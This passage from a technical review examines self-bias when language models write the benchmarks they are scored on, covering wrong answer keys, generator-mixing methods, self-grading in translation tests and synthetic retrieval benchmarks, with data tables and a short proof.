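Some models had probably seen the human benchmarks in training, which raised their scores on those tests and lowered their measured self-bias. But this could not have distorted the averages. The seven models were also the reference group in this experiment, so their relative scores on the human test always average exactly 1, no matter which of them had seen it.

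The researchers then changed one part of a benchmark at a time to find out where the advantage came from.

| Possible source | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | The model rewords human-written questions, and the human keys stay the same | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable subjects | The model writes the questions, but other wording and other keys replace its own | 0.025 | 0.008 |
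| Wrong keys | The model writes the keys for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| All together | The model writes everything | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the largest share to wrong answer keys, at 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These are shares of the sum of the three parts, which exceeds the measured total by 33% in mathematics and 19% in language understanding. The parts evidently overlap, so their order of importance is more reliable than the percentages.

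The figure for subjects is the least certain. Calculating it meant rewording and answering every generated question, which was too much work for people, so OpenAI's o3-mini did both. Any errors o3-mini shared with the generators, two of which were also OpenAI models, would have carried over into the replacement answer keys. The figures for wording and wrong keys do not depend on o3-mini.

Yuan and colleagues also offer a proof that models do better on their own keys. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question. A model that writes a key and later answers the question again matches itself with probability $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. For $T$ models, the average of this figure exceeds the average over all pairs of key-writer and answerer, with self-pairs included, by

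$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_y \big(p_i(y) - p_j(y)\big)^2,$$

which cannot be negative. It is zero only if all the models answer alike. The result is about averages, so an individual model can still do better on someone else's key. If one model answers "A" 60% of the time and "B" otherwise, it matches itself 52% of the time, but it matches a model that always answers "A" 60% of the time.

### Mixing the generators

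The SILENCER method tries to remove self-bias in four steps:

1. The generators pool their lists of topics and other attributes, so that no single model decides what the test covers.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. All the generators answer each question, and the original writer reads their reasoning and reconsiders its key.
4. The method combines the separate benchmarks. It gives more weight to those on which the models' scores agree with their scores on the combined test.

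The table shows self-bias followed by the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests.

| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121; 0.79 | 0.080; 0.68 | 0.110; 0.65 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100; 0.84 | 0.052; 0.71 | 0.093; 0.66 |
| With equal mixing of the benchmarks | 0.022; 0.92 | 0.008; 0.80 | 0.018; 0.78 |
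| With weighted mixing | 0.014; 0.94 | 0.001; 0.83 | 0.005; 0.81 |

The correlation with human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, averaged over these three tasks and a second way of generating items. The full method uses about 30% more tokens.

Mixing reduced self-bias far more than the other steps did, but part of that reduction follows from how self-bias is defined, because when every model takes the same mixed test, one generator's relative gain is another's loss. The average therefore shows only whether the generators as a group gained on the reference models, and it could be near zero even if one of them had a large advantage. The higher correlation is better evidence that the tests improved.

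Revising the answer keys (step 3) reduced self-bias less than the keys' share of that bias would suggest. By itself, it lowered self-bias in mathematics by only 8%, from 0.121 to 0.111. The model that wrote each question still decides its final key, and the share of keys that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Choosing less similar models might help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates how similarly 38 models write from how well their responses compress together. Panels of five dissimilar models gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable panels. Nobody seems to have tried this for answer keys.

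### Models that grade as well as write

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, found self-bias in translation, where a wrong answer key cannot be the cause because there is no single correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each of several translation directions. All three then translated every text, and the model that had written a text graded the translations from 1 to 6.

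The table gives the average rank of each translator for translations into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Lower is better.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. A buyer who had only one of these tests would choose whichever model had written it.

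Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means that the model ranks higher on its own test. Self-bias was −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT and −0.55 for Claude. To separate writing from grading, they had an independent translation metric grade the same kind of test, and the bias shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude. Most of GPT's advantage therefore came from the texts it wrote, and most of Claude's came from its grading.

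Models may have an advantage on texts they wrote partly because they repeat themselves in languages they know poorly. In the Aymara and Bemba texts, Gemini's output was badly repetitive 22% of the time and GPT's 6%. Gemini was also better than the other models at turning its own repetitive texts into normal English. Claude's texts had no such repetition, which fits its small advantage on texts it wrote. The bias towards the writer was clearly smaller on the 50 most varied texts out of each 200 than on the 50 least varied.

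Translations from English showed little self-bias, never more than 0.15 in either direction. Among the translations into English, Gemini was an exception on Kurdish, where it did not favour itself.

These figures measure disagreement between models rather than error, because each model's ranking is compared with the other two models' rankings instead of a known correct one. Those two models also favour themselves, which pushes the third model down in their rankings, so even a perfectly fair model would appear to favour itself. Human rankings of the same translations would show how much of each figure is actual self-preference.

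Self-bias matters most when models are close in quality. When tested on Bemba, three weaker open models, Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3, were ranked in the same order by each of the same three models. A generated test may therefore be good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, even if it can't fairly compare the model that wrote it with a close competitor.

### Comparing retrieval systems

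A developer who compares retrieval systems normally uses the same answering model with all of them, so any advantage that model has on the test should largely cancel out. The comparison then depends on whether the questions can show which system finds the right passages.

Liu and colleagues tested four systems. HippoRAG and GraphRAG turn the documents into a graph of linked facts. OG-RAG organises them under a set of concepts that experts drew up. Semantic search, the usual method, finds passages whose numerical representations resemble that of the question. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy, in percent, on the three versions of HotpotQA.

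| Passages supplied | Original items | Replaced names | Directly generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 1.4 | 19.0 |
| The correct ones | 83.8 | 43.2 | 69.0 |
| From HippoRAG | 86.5 | 47.3 | 66.0 |
| From semantic search | 83.8 | 44.6 | 67.0 |
| From GraphRAG | 85.1 | 36.5 | 24.0 |
| From OG-RAG | 85.1 | 29.7 | 26.0 |
| Spread between the four systems | 2.7 | 17.6 | 43.0 |

A wider spread between systems' scores does not by itself show that a set of questions is better. Liu and colleagues argue that the original items hide differences between the systems because GPT-5 already knows many of the answers, and that replacing the names reveals these differences. The spread grows from 3 points to 18 when the names are replaced, but it is 43 points on the directly generated items, which they call low-quality.

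Lower leakage should widen the spread somewhat. Suppose that a system finds the correct passages for a share $r$ of the questions, and that GPT-5 otherwise answers as if it had no passages. Its accuracy is then

$$Acc_{\text{no context}} + r \times \text{answerability gain}.$$

If the systems had found passages as well as before, the spread would have grown in proportion to the gain, which is 34 points on the original items, 42 with replaced names and 50 with direct generation. The original spread of 2.7 points would have grown to only 3.3 with replaced names and 4.0 with direct generation. Chance could explain part of the remaining increase, but hardly a spread of 43 points. The new items must also have changed how well the systems found passages, or how much the wrong passages lowered their scores.

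The poor results of GraphRAG and OG-RAG could reflect a real weakness in those systems or a defect in the items. For example, a generator that used the same few invented names in many items would cause errors in any system that links passages by name. HippoRAG also links facts in a graph and did well, so repeated names would not fully explain the results, but they would be easy to count.

The results for the other answering models and for WikiHop weaken the argument further. The table shows the spread between the four systems in percentage points.

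| Style | Answering model | Original items | Replaced names | Directly generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 3 | 18 | 43 |
| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 11 | 48 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 16 | 55 |
| WikiHop | GPT-5 | 19 | 10 | 26 |
| WikiHop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 9 | 40 |
| WikiHop | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 14 | 50 |

On WikiHop, replacing the names narrowed the spread for all three models. In Liu and colleagues' results, HippoRAG beat GraphRAG and OG-RAG on the original HotpotQA and WikiHop items with every answering model, although they also say the original benchmarks conceal its advantage over both.

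Small samples make small differences in score unreliable. On the HotpotQA items with replaced names, GPT-5 answered 35 of 74 questions correctly with HippoRAG and 33 with semantic search, which is not a meaningful difference. It answered only 32 correctly when given the right passages, which was supposed to be the upper limit. Larger leaderboards have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analyzed 14 benchmarks and found that 12 had more than one model in the leading group after allowing for chance.

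### Evidence that a ranking is right

To check whether their method was stable, Liu and colleagues generated the WikiHop items with replaced names four times. The best and worst systems were the same each time. Their positions are therefore less likely to be due to chance in the choice of names, but a systematic defect would also produce the same result each time.

A more direct check would be to record whether each system found the passages a question needs. If HippoRAG scores higher because it retrieves better, it should find them more often. A researcher could also damage a system on purpose, for example by removing a needed passage from 10% of its results and then from 20%. On a valid test, the undamaged system should score highest and the 20% version lowest, with drops of about the expected size.

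The most convincing check is whether real users' questions produce the same ranking. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compares human-written questions with questions GPT-4o wrote from documents. It uses two public datasets and two from a software company, with about 100 questions of each kind per dataset.

They first varied only the retrieval settings, such as whether the system supplied one, five or ten passages. On most measures, the generated and human questions produced similar rankings of the four settings. The average Kendall correlation was 0.84 on a measure of shared wording and 0.67 on a measure of similar meaning. Four settings make six pairs, so 0.67 corresponds to one reversed pair. But on a measure of whether the most relevant passages came first, the correlation was only 0.08. The generated questions were easier, and a single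 passage was usually enough to answer them, whereas the human questions often needed more.

Agreement was much worse when van Elburg and colleagues kept retrieval settings fixed and compared five answering models. Some correlations were negative, so models that did worse on the human questions tended to do better on the generated ones. GPT-4o was one of the five models, so self-bias may be part of the reason.
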